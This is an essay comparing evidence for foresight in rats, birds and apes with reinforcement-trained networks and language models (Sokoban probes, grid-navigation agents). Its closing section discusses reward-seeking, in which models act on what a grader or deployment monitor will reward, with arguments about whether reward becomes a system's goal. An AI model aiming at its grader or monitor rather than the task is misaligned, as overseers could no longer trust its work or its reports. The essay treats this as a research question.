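An eligibility trace would produce this decline, but the limit is not fixed. In their last study, Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths put some rats in the box without the lever before each session, and these rats did learn with a 64-second delay. In *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*, Dickinson, Watt and Varga repeated the effect with a 32-second delay and found that free food during the extra time in the box reduced the benefit.

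The likely explanation is that the box competes with the lever press as a predictor of food. If a rat eats only in the box, it comes to expect food there and learns little about pressing when a pellet arrives. Time in the box without food weakens that expectation. A learner with cached values could show the same competition, so the rats may have learned across a one-minute delay without representing a pellet a minute away. Urcelay and Jonkman reported in 2019 that delayed food makes habits more likely. Rats that had worked for delayed food were less sensitive to its devaluation than rats that had worked for immediate food.

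### Illness hours after a meal

In 1966 John Garcia and his colleagues reported that rats avoided a sweet drink after a single illness that began more than an hour after they drank it. The following year, James Smith and David Roll found that rats formed such aversions even when the illness came up to twelve hours after the drink. Yet rats fail to connect a lever press with food that arrives 64 seconds later.

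The mechanism links only some cues to a given outcome. Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that also set off a light and a noise. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that received shocks avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. This makes sense because bad food often makes an animal ill hours later, and the food is a likelier cause than anything the animal has seen or heard in the meantime.

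The rat refuses the drink only after the twelve hours have passed. While the rat is ill, its brain connects the sickness with a stored trace of the taste. The taste then becomes unpleasant, and the rat rejects it at the next sip. The rat need not represent an illness twelve hours ahead, just as a person who gags at the smell of a drink that once made her sick need not calculate when she would vomit. Roll and Smith found that rats could form the aversion even if they were under anaesthetic during the treatment that caused the illness. Learning across a long delay is evidence that the trace lasts, but only a test at the moment of choice can show whether the animal is looking ahead.

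### Learning a maze without food

Other rats learned a maze before they had found any food in it. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a 14-junction maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. Until then, the third group took many more wrong turns than the group that always found food. On the twelfth day, after one meal in the maze, the third group made about as few errors as the always-fed group. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the animal does not show what it has learned until it has a reason to.

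The third group must have learned something useful during its ten days without food, because the first meal alone cannot explain the sudden change. If the rats passed cached values back one step per trial, a single meal would improve only the last turn. With a long eligibility trace, one meal might strengthen the correct choice at every junction, because a rat that takes a wrong turn reaches a dead end and has to come back, so its last choice at each junction is the correct one. But then the rats that always found food should have improved just as suddenly after their first meal, and they took days.

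Reinforcement theorists had good replies. The experimenters took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which may have been rewarding, and the rats without food did slowly make fewer errors. Clark Hull, the leading reinforcement theorist of the time, also came to believe that the size of a reward affects how strongly an animal expresses a habit more than how strong the habit is. On this view, the rats had built up correct habits during their unfed runs, and food made them use those habits. This keeps the idea of habit but gives up much of the law of effect, because a large reward no longer strengthens a habit much more than a trivial one does.

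The maze therefore shows that rats can learn a route with little or no reward, but not that they thought of food at each junction. A 1949 experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman comes closer to showing that rats think of an outcome before they act. Their rats learned that a left turn led to one distinctive box and a right turn to another, with food in both. The experimenters then put the rats directly into each box and shocked them in one. Back at the junction, most rats turned towards the other box. No turn had ever led to a shock, so the rats must have combined what they knew about where each turn led with what they had since learned about the boxes. The experiment has the same logic as outcome devaluation and the same timescale, since the box was only seconds away.

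### Needs that have not yet arisen

A rat that presses a lever for food is already hungry. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only people can act to meet a need they do not currently have, such as by packing tomorrow's lunch after a large dinner. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* attributes the hypothesis to Thomas Suddendorf, a sceptic about animal planning, and stresses that it is hard to test. An experimenter has to be sure that the animal does not simply want the reward now.

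Some birds store food for later, which biologists call caching, but this alone is weak evidence of foresight. Scrub-jays are so strongly driven to cache that they will hide stones when they have no food. Stronger evidence would be that they choose what to store, and where, to suit a future need.

In 2007 Caroline Raby and her colleagues tested this with eight western scrub-jays. Over six days, each bird spent some mornings in one compartment, where it found breakfast, and others in a second compartment, where it found nothing for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds could not cache it. Then, on one evening, they received whole pine nuts and could enter both compartments. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that the birds cached an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

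The powdered food was the most important control because it meant the jays had never cached in these compartments during the experiment, so they could not have been rewarded for putting food in the right one. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food at breakfast, and the jays preferred to cache in each one the food it had lacked. Sara Shettleworth, a comparative psychologist, told Science News, in *Bird Plans*, that the results were the first in any animal to "unambiguously" meet the criteria for planning.

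Shettleworth also suggested an alternative, which Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) call compensatory caching in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. A jay may simply tend to store a food where it has not come across that food before. Spreading supplies would protect them from a thief that raids one place, and the jay would not need to think ahead to breakfast. Wild American crows similarly carry walnuts up to two kilometres and do not store them near walnut trees.

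Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which the two explanations predict opposite results. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in a three-day cycle, while the food alternated between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts in a two-day cycle. Suppose a jay visits compartment A on days 1, 4 and 7, and peanuts come on odd days. By day 7 it has found peanuts there twice and macadamias once, so a bird that evens out its supplies should store macadamias in A. A bird that plans for its next visit should store peanuts instead, because that visit falls on day 10, when macadamias will be provided.

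The jays did neither. They spread both foods evenly over the compartments, and they also cached evenly in a second experiment that compared food with no food. This result counts against both explanations, but not decisively. Planning would have required the birds to work out two overlapping cycles. Compensatory caching would have required only a rough count, but two visits against one is a much weaker contrast than Raby's birds experienced, since each of her compartments had always been the same.

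Raby's result has not generalised well to other species either. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, reports that Canada jays did not prefer to cache food where they had learned to expect no breakfast.

### Storing food while full

Two other studies directly set a present desire against a future one, which Raby's experiments did not do. Both used specific satiety, in which an animal that has eaten its fill of one food loses its appetite for that food but not for others. Sérgio Correia and colleagues (2007) tested scrub-jays, and Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton (2012) tested Eurasian jays. Before caching, the birds ate one food until they were tired of it, and they sometimes ate a different food before recovering their caches. They came to favour caching the food they would want at recovery, even when they had little appetite for it at the time.

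If the birds had done this at their first opportunity, it would be powerful evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but they cached and recovered food several times. Amodio and colleagues point out that a jay that recovers a welcome food may remember caching it, so that the pleasant result reinforces the earlier choice and the jay repeats it next time. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Michael Corballis also objected that the birds in the scrub-jay study had not stored more of the food that was going to become more desirable.

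Reinforcement through memory cannot explain Raby's experiments, because the birds had no earlier caches to remember, and compensatory caching cannot explain the experiments on satiety. But Amodio and colleagues think the two together could account for all the published results.

*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes a computer model that combines two mechanisms. First, a simulated bird gradually becomes more inclined to cache food in places where it has been hungry, such as an empty compartment, so the model covers experiments in which birds recover nothing during training. Second, when the bird searches for a cache, memory reactivates the connections that were active when it hid the food, and the search strengthens those connections if it succeeds or weakens them if it fails. The simulated bird remembers what it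 hid, where and how long ago, but it never represents a future meal.

This model reproduced the main findings of 28 experiments, 11 of them on planning. A rival model that included explicit planning of each cache did no better. Brea and colleagues adjusted the model separately for each experiment, which makes the fit less impressive. With a single set of parameter values for all 28, it could not capture how much the results varied. The model shows that the experiments can be explained without planning, but not that jays use the same mechanism.

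When they simulated the experiments with the original numbers of birds, the simulations reproduced the most important statistical results only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, they did so 85 to 90 per cent of the time. So even if the model were exactly right, a faithful repetition with eight jays could easily fail, and neither Raby's success nor the failure with Canada jays is strong evidence.

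### Apes and ravens that keep their tools

Animals that store food may have inherited an ability that works only for storing food, so other researchers tested animals with tools. The psychologist Endel Tulving had proposed the spoon test, named after an Estonian story about a girl who dreams of a pudding she cannot eat because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the test if it collects a tool in one place for a task it will meet later in another.

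In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested bonobos and orangutans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Then, with the apparatus visible but out of reach, they chose from a set of suitable and unsuitable tools. A keeper led them to a waiting room and cleared away whatever they had left behind. An hour later they were let back in, and they could use the apparatus if they had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

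The apes chose and kept suitable tools more often than expected by chance, but individuals varied greatly. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 trials, according to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*. After a 14-hour delay, she returned with the right tool 7 times in 11, as Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports, and a bonobo called Kuno did so 8 times in 12. In a third experiment, the apes still succeeded when they could not see the apparatus while choosing a tool.

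In the final control experiment, apes that returned with the right tool received a reward but had no apparatus to use it on. If apes carried tools only because reward had strengthened the behavior, these apes should have done so too. Two of the four never brought the tool back, and the other two seldom did. This suggests that apes carry tools in order to use them. But these apes had not taken part in the earlier experiments, and a long time passed between picking up the tool and receiving the reward, with nothing to connect the two. An animal that learned only by reinforcement might also fail under these conditions.

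*An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* notes the further difficulty that the apes in these tests did not hide or protect their tools and often lost them.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) ran a longer series of tests on five hand-raised ravens, four in each task. In one task, a stone of the right size opened a box of food. In the other, the birds could trade a person a bottle cap for food. Ravens do not normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so an inherited talent for caching is a less plausible explanation for their performance.

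After training, the ravens saw the baited box when they had no stone, or met the person who wanted the cap when they had no cap. An hour later, in another place, they chose between the useful object and three useless ones. They could use it 15 minutes after that. On average, they chose and used the stone in 11 of 14 trials. They took the cap on 143 of 144 occasions and exchanged about 78 per cent of the caps they took. When the delay was 17 hours, they succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the stone and 96 per cent with the cap.

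The researchers then added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens always took it when no useful object was available, but when the stone or the cap was there, they chose it over the food in about 73 per cent of trials, even though they had to wait 15 minutes for the better food. When they could use the object straight away, they chose it every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the object cannot just have been attractive in itself, because it would have been equally attractive whatever the delay. They also stress that every raven chose the useful object on its first trial, before any choice from the tray had been rewarded.

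### How a stone becomes valuable

In *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), apes exchanged objects for food after a delay. The paper concedes that they may have chosen the right object because they had so often been rewarded with it. Lind (2018) built a model of this possibility in *What can associative learning do for planning?* and used it to simulate both the ape and the raven experiments.

The model stores a cached value for each action in a situation and another for the situation itself. It updates both by the usual rule for cached values, but uses the worth of whatever comes next instead of the reward. That worth is its inborn value, which is high for food, plus any learned value. An object or place that regularly leads to food therefore becomes rewarding, as a trainer's clicker does for a dog. Psychologists call such a thing a conditioned reinforcer.

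Lind used a learning rate of 0.2 and gave good food a value of 6 and every action a starting value of 1. The calculation here starts the sight of the food box at 0 and leaves out the small cost that Lind gave each action. With each successful use of the stone, value passes back from the box to picking up the stone, as it passed from the food tray to the lever in Daw and colleagues' example. After eight successes, the sight of the box has a value of 5.0 and picking up the stone has a value of 3.1. Five unrewarded attempts with a useless object lower the value of picking it up from 1 to 0.33.

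When the tray appears, the simulated raven usually takes the stone without predicting that the box will come back. A delay of 17 hours makes little difference because the stored values hardly fade. This also explains why ravens seem to cope with a 17-hour delay when Dickinson's rats struggled with 64 seconds. The rats had to learn from delayed food, but the ravens had already learned the value of the stone and the cap from food that came immediately.

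Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study with the same settings. They chose useful objects well above chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments. Lind attributes this to the ravens' longer training and their experience with the useless objects. The model also reproduced the ravens' preference for the stone and cap over a small piece of food, and their improvement when they could use the object immediately. Without the second kind of value, the simulated animals never learned to take the useful object and increasingly took the small piece of food.

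The model did not match the animals perfectly. It did worse with the stone than the ravens did, and it brought the tool back more often than the apes did in Mulcahy and Call's control. Lind also had to guess what the animals had known beforehand and how much better one food was than the other. He concludes only that associative learning cannot be ruled out.

That weakens both of Kabadayi and Osvath's main arguments. If training had already made the object valuable, the ravens would be expected to choose it on the first trial. Their perfect score without a delay does show that their choices depended on timing. But in that test they had walked past the box or the person moments before choosing, and each correct choice could be rewarded immediately, which would keep the object's value high.

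Osvath and Kabadayi answered earlier critics in *Contrary to the gospel, ravens do plan flexibly* (2018). They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the senses, in areas for which the animal has no inherited predisposition. Lind replies that his model meets this definition, although it cannot imagine an outcome. I don't think this settles the dispute for either side. It mainly shows that the definition is too broad, because an animal can make good decisions about the future using values it stored earlier.

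A better test makes several tools equally valuable, so that the right choice depends only on the coming task. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and let them reach the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen, and passed over a less attractive piece of food and tools that had been useful for other tasks. A value attached to each tool cannot explain this, because the right choice changed with the apparatus. A crow might still have remembered the apparatus and picked the tool that went with it, without anticipating that the apparatus would return. But even this would require Lind's model to have a memory of absent things.

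### Grading the evidence

Many laboratories have found strong evidence that animals know what an action brings about when the outcome follows within seconds. The best devaluation experiments rule out both further reinforcement and Pavlovian effects as explanations.

The evidence that animals link an action to an outcome minutes or hours away is moderate at best. Rats can learn to press a lever for food that comes half a minute later, but we can infer little from this about what they represent when they press. The crows' choice of a specific tool is more persuasive than the longer delays in the ape and raven experiments, because the choice depended on the task ahead.

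The evidence that animals act for a future need is weak. The ape, raven and crow experiments do not test this, since the animals probably already wanted the food when they chose the tool. The evidence comes mainly from studies of small groups of jays, and those by Raby, Correia and Cheke were all done with Clayton or her collaborators. None of this confirms the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because experiments that cannot detect an ability cannot show that it is missing.

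Combining the two methods could work better. Suppose ravens like cheese and meat equally, and learn to exchange a stone for cheese and a cap for meat. On mornings without any exchange, they also learn that they will be given all the cheese they can eat. One evening they eat meat until they are tired of it, and then choose one object to keep for an exchange after the next morning's cheese. A raven that follows its present appetite should take the stone. One that relies on stored values should have no preference, and one that acts for tomorrow's appetite should take the cap. Only each bird's first choice would count, because after that it could learn from the exchange which object to take.

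## Can training by reward produce a system that looks ahead?

Lind's simulated ravens never predicted an outcome, because he built them only to store values. A large neural network is not limited to storing values. A policy gradient strengthens any computation that leads to reward, including any prediction of outcomes, so a network trained with a "model-free" rule may still make model-based choices.

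Natural selection is a precedent for a process without foresight producing foresight. It only makes variants more common when they leave more offspring, yet it produced animals with brains that can predict, including people who plant walnut trees for their grandchildren. It also produced organisms without foresight, such as sunflowers, and the precedent doesn't show how often such a process leads to foresight.

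Reward training favours foresight only if the network can predict and predicting earns more reward than simpler rules do. Often a simpler rule earns just as much, as running to the right did in CoinRun.

### The two-step task

A rat in a devaluation test has to combine two things it learned separately. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which people can do this repeatedly. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials for money. On the first screen they chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to one screen (here called pink) 70 per cent of the time and to another (here called blue) 30 per cent of the time, and B did the reverse. Each of these screens offered two more options, whose chances of paying drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

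Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen, which is rare after A, and wins. A learner that simply repeats rewarded actions will tend to choose A again. A learner that uses the transition probabilities will tend to switch to B, because B is the better way back to the blue screen. If it valued both screens at 0.5 before the win and values the blue one at 0.7 afterwards, its calculation is

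value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

A loss after a rare transition has the opposite effect:

| What happened after the last first-screen choice | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

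People used both strategies to some degree. They repeated rewarded choices more often, but the effect of a reward also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weights were 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. Unlike a devaluation test, the task keeps delivering rewards, so ordinary reinforcement continues. The two strategies differ in whether a reward makes people more or less likely to repeat a choice.

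### A network trained on many versions of the task

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested whether a network trained by a model-free rule would also switch after a rare win. They used a policy gradient with a critic to train a recurrent network on a version of the task. In such a network, activity at one step feeds into the next, so it can carry information forward.

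The researchers changed the rewards to make planning more useful. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* uses simulations to show that planning does not make choices more accurate in the original task, so reward would do little to train a network to plan. In the new version, one second screen gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the better screen was chosen at random for each episode of ten trials. Each first choice led to its usual screen 75 per cent of the time. The choice that usually led to the better screen therefore averaged 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 rewards per trial, and the other averaged 0.30. A network that always made the same first choice would average 0.50 over many episodes. To do better, it had to detect which screen was better in each episode and choose accordingly.

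In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) analysed a similar task in more detail, with transition probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. After training, they froze the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, so reward could no longer change them. The network still adjusted its choices as the payoffs changed, and after winning on a rare screen it tended to switch, as a model-based learner would. They found this pattern in networks from eight separate training runs.

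The network also estimated the reward to come. In one of the eight networks, Wang and colleagues compared the errors in these estimates with the errors that model-based and model-free learners would make. The model-based errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's errors, and the model-free errors for almost none.

### Slow learning and fast learning

During training, reward slowly adjusts the network's weights over thousands of episodes. The network also learns more quickly within each episode, because its activity carries a record of its past actions and rewards. This record affects its next choice even when the weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues call the process meta-reinforcement learning, because one procedure for learning from reward produces another.

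The rule that trains a network can be very different from the learning procedure the network acquires. In one simulation, a network chose between two actions whose payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes changed quickly. The rule that trained its weights had a learning rate of 0.00005. The network's choices implied a learning rate thousands of times higher, which rose further when the payoffs were changing quickly. People also make this adjustment, but nobody had programmed it into the network.

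Another simulation was based on an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who gave monkeys a long series of problems in which they chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which covered food. The monkeys learned slowly at first, but after much practice they needed only one trial with a new pair to know which object to choose. Of 50 networks trained on a similar task with pictures, 14 reached the highest level of performance, and these also needed only one trial. The result of that trial determined their later choices without changing any of their weights.

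This kind of fast learning depends on the network receiving its past rewards as input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input in 2016, the network performed at chance both on the two-step task and on simpler choices between two sources of reward. The training rule still used the rewards to adjust the weights, but the network had no information about which option was yielding reward in the current episode. In these experiments, reward therefore both changes the network and gives it information, whereas the score that trains a language model usually only changes the model.

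Wang and colleagues note that the input can be anything closely related to the reward, such as the taste of juice, instead of the reward itself. They also suggest that dopamine may both change connections and carry information about recent rewards. In earlier experiments, rats chose a lever less often if researchers blocked dopamine when that lever produced food. The 2018 network behaved similarly when the researchers lowered the prediction error it received as input, even though its weights were frozen. A change in behaviour after a change in dopamine therefore does not prove that any connections have changed.

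Some evidence suggests that the brain also separates the two kinds of learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment in which animals had to track which option was currently rewarded. Their improvement from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while their learning within a session depended on that region's continuing activity.

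### A rule that looks like a prediction

The network's choices match those of a learner that looks ahead, but a simpler process could produce them too. The network might keep track of which second screen is giving rewards and have a fixed response for each case, such as "choose B when blue is giving rewards". Slow training would have fitted these responses to the transition probabilities, so the network would not need to predict which screen would follow its choice. Wang and colleagues raised this possibility in 2016 and suspected that their network worked this way.

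The 2018 paper looked at the influence of the last five trials, not just the last one, and found a pattern in the network similar to one in rats. According to the paper, this pattern rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. But a network that gradually accumulates evidence about which screen is giving rewards would also be influenced by several past trials, so the analysis does not obviously exclude fixed responses of this kind.

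The two-step task makes such a shortcut easy because it has only two cases to tell apart. To look for foresight in a trained network, researchers need a task with too many situations for the network to store a response to each, and a way to examine what the network computes before it acts.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a character pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The character cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. The network gained 10 points for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

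The trained agent could solve levels it had never seen, and it solved more of them when the network ran for a few extra steps before its first move. This suggests planning, since a fixed response to each position should not improve with extra computation, but it does not show what the network computes during those steps.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tracked the benefit of thinking time through training by comparing an agent given eight extra thinking steps with the same agent given none. A benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It kept growing for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the agent became able to solve those without the extra time. Agents also often made a few pointless moves at the start of a level, but did so less when they had extra time to compute. Eight such moves lose only 0.08 points, while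 completing the level earns 10.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) then looked for the plans themselves, using probes, which are small programs trained to read specific information from a network's activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step there and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Both kinds of information were present before the agent moved, and the decoded plan improved as the network continued to compute. Information about where a box will go describes an action's effect as well as the action itself, so it comes close to the link between them that foresight requires.

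A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information. The probe might compute the route from a record of the walls and boxes, or the information might have no effect on the agent's moves. The researchers therefore took levels with a short route and a longer one, and directly altered the network's activity to represent the longer route as the plan. The agent usually took the longer route. The 2024 study had also reported that its probe could be used to change what the agent did.

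Intervention thus tests whether the represented link affects the choice, a part of the definition that decoding does not test. A change that merely disrupted the network would make the agent play badly in many different ways. If the change instead makes the agent follow a particular route that it would not otherwise have taken, that is much better evidence that the altered activity was its plan.

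*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how such a network builds its plan. For each square, some parts of the network store the direction in which the agent or a box will move. Others extend a path from one square to the next. By tracing these operations, the researchers could explain much of how the plan forms without relying only on probes.

This is the strongest evidence that reward can produce a system that looks ahead. The network began with random weights and had no human plans to imitate, so its ability to plan must have come from training, helped by a design suited to grids and repeated computation. Its foresight is narrow, because it plans moves only within one level, which lasts no more than 120 steps. These experiments also don't show that the agent represents the points it will earn.

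### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Language models are harder to test because they can fail for many reasons. A model that builds the wrong tower of blocks may not be able to measure them, or may be able to measure them but not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from its use. They define goal-directedness as

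goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model builds a tower 17 cm high. Random choices would produce 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it fully used its abilities. Its goal-directedness is therefore 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the best score a model could reach by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. A model could measure as often as it liked. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement but only 0.2 cm after averaging 16. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's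 height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally well during the tower task.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what it could have built by fully using its abilities.

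Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation than when the models had to organize the work themselves, so length alone does not explain the shortfall. The models might still lack some ability to organize work, though the records show that they nearly always had the right approach.

In another task, models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them, with one action in five going wrong at random. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the best result their separate abilities would allow. Anyone judging them by their raw scores would have mistaken limited ability for weak pursuit of the goal.

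However, this measure of goal-directedness differs from the one psychologists use with rats. It depends only on the score, so a model with a fixed habit of measuring every block 16 times could do very well without predicting what the measurements would achieve. A low score can also result from a competing aim. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurement. The tests cover only the goal stated in the instructions, and the models are now old. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the replies they were supposed to wait for.

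### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and examine. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to move to a goal one square at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open spaces to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

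The model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal 97.3 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time in the largest. The figure was 100 per cent in open grids but only 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a preference for moving in one direction.

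The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In that condition, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

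Collecting a useless key achieves nothing, so the key resembles a food that a rat no longer wants. The model's attraction to it might therefore be something like a habit, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that it comes from the association between keys and progress in games. But the model might have wrongly predicted that the key would be useful. The two explanations would be easier to separate if the researchers first checked whether the model could describe what the key did in that grid.

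### Mistakes that make sense on the wrong map

Arghal and colleagues used probes to find out what the model represented before it began to reason about its next move. Their best probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It recovered the approximate positions of the model and the goal, usually to within two squares, but was poor at finding walls. This rough map can help researchers judge whether the model made a wrong move because it wasn't pursuing the goal or because it was mistaken about the grid.

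On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations explain a substantial part of the failures. The idea is sound, since a bad map can lead a person the wrong way, but an incorrect map will also make some mistakes look sensible by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices better than the decoded map did. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the decoded map's success rate, but it also let more moves count as correct.

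The researchers also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. For longer sequences, the probe did better using activity from before the reasoning, predicting five moves in a row correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is too weak a baseline because paths often continue in a straight line, so a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would also get some sequences right. A fairer comparison would use a predictor given this direction and the usual shape of paths, but no information about the model's plan.

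Interventions gave much weaker results than in Sokoban. Altering one layer of the network, at the places where the probes had found the map, did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Altering every layer where the model reads the grid is similar to showing it another grid. The probes therefore show that the model's activity contains information about the goal and some of the coming moves, but not that the model uses a plan to choose its moves.

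### Where the foresight comes from

Even if better interventions revealed a plan in GPT-OSS-20B, they would not show that reward had produced it. Before any reward training, a language model learns to predict text that includes route directions, explanations of games and stories about people who plan. Predicting text can also require a representation of what the text describes. Arghal and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. They also cite evidence that language models sometimes select a later word before writing the words that lead up to it.

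A model that learned from text that keys open doors, and fetches a key for that reason, is using foresight just as much as one that learned this from reward. But where the foresight came from affects what we can conclude about training. Reward might build a new ability to look ahead, or it might only make a model use an ability it already had, much as rewarding the Qwen mathematics model for almost anything made it write more code.

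Researchers could separate these possibilities by taking a checkpoint from before reward training and training one copy with real scores for reaching the goal and another with random scores. They could then test all three models in new grids, using the same probes and interventions. If altering a decoded plan redirected only the copy trained with real scores, reward probably created the plan or led the model to use it. If altering the plan redirected the original checkpoint just as well, the model would have learned from text to look ahead.

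## Do language models act on what they believe will be rewarded?

A model can plan a route through a grid to a goal square without representing the score it earns for arriving. OpenAI's models could likewise have learned to mention goblins without representing the grader that favoured those answers. But a model might also write something because it expects a grader to approve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may also be a process that scores a later test, or a monitor that checks the model's work once people are using it.

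### Does reward become the goal?

A policy gradient only makes the computations behind a rewarded action more likely to happen again in similar situations. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that many of his colleagues had misunderstood what reward does. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward, and some researchers had inferred that a capable enough system trained this way would want reward above all.

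Turner imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at that moment, which are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later discover what the button does and be able to press it, but no past reward has strengthened pressing it. If the robot wants a tidy room by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually make the robot want to press buttons.

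Turner argued that selecting for reward need not produce systems that want reward, since evolution selected for leaving offspring, yet people mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with reward, as the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the most rewarding policy, but they assume that it tries every action, whereas many people, for example, never try the most rewarding drugs.

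One reply to Turner is that meta-reinforcement learning can produce networks that pursue reward by their own procedure, so nobody can infer a trained system's goals from the rule that trained it. This reply applies less clearly to language models, because they usually do not receive their past rewards as input.

Other critics argued that the answer depends on how capable the system is. A system that understands its situation can do whatever it expects to be rewarded. Graders make mistakes, and every mistake gives a system that aims at the grader's verdict an advantage over one that aims at the task. The advantage grows as the system gets better at predicting the grader, though there would be none if the reward matched the task perfectly.

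Training can strengthen reasoning about what will be rewarded only if the system sometimes reasons that way already. In 2022 Turner thought a system was unlikely to do so, because it would come to care about other things before it had any concept of reward, just as children love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reward training before its own reward training begins. Turner later accepted that this undermined one of his arguments.

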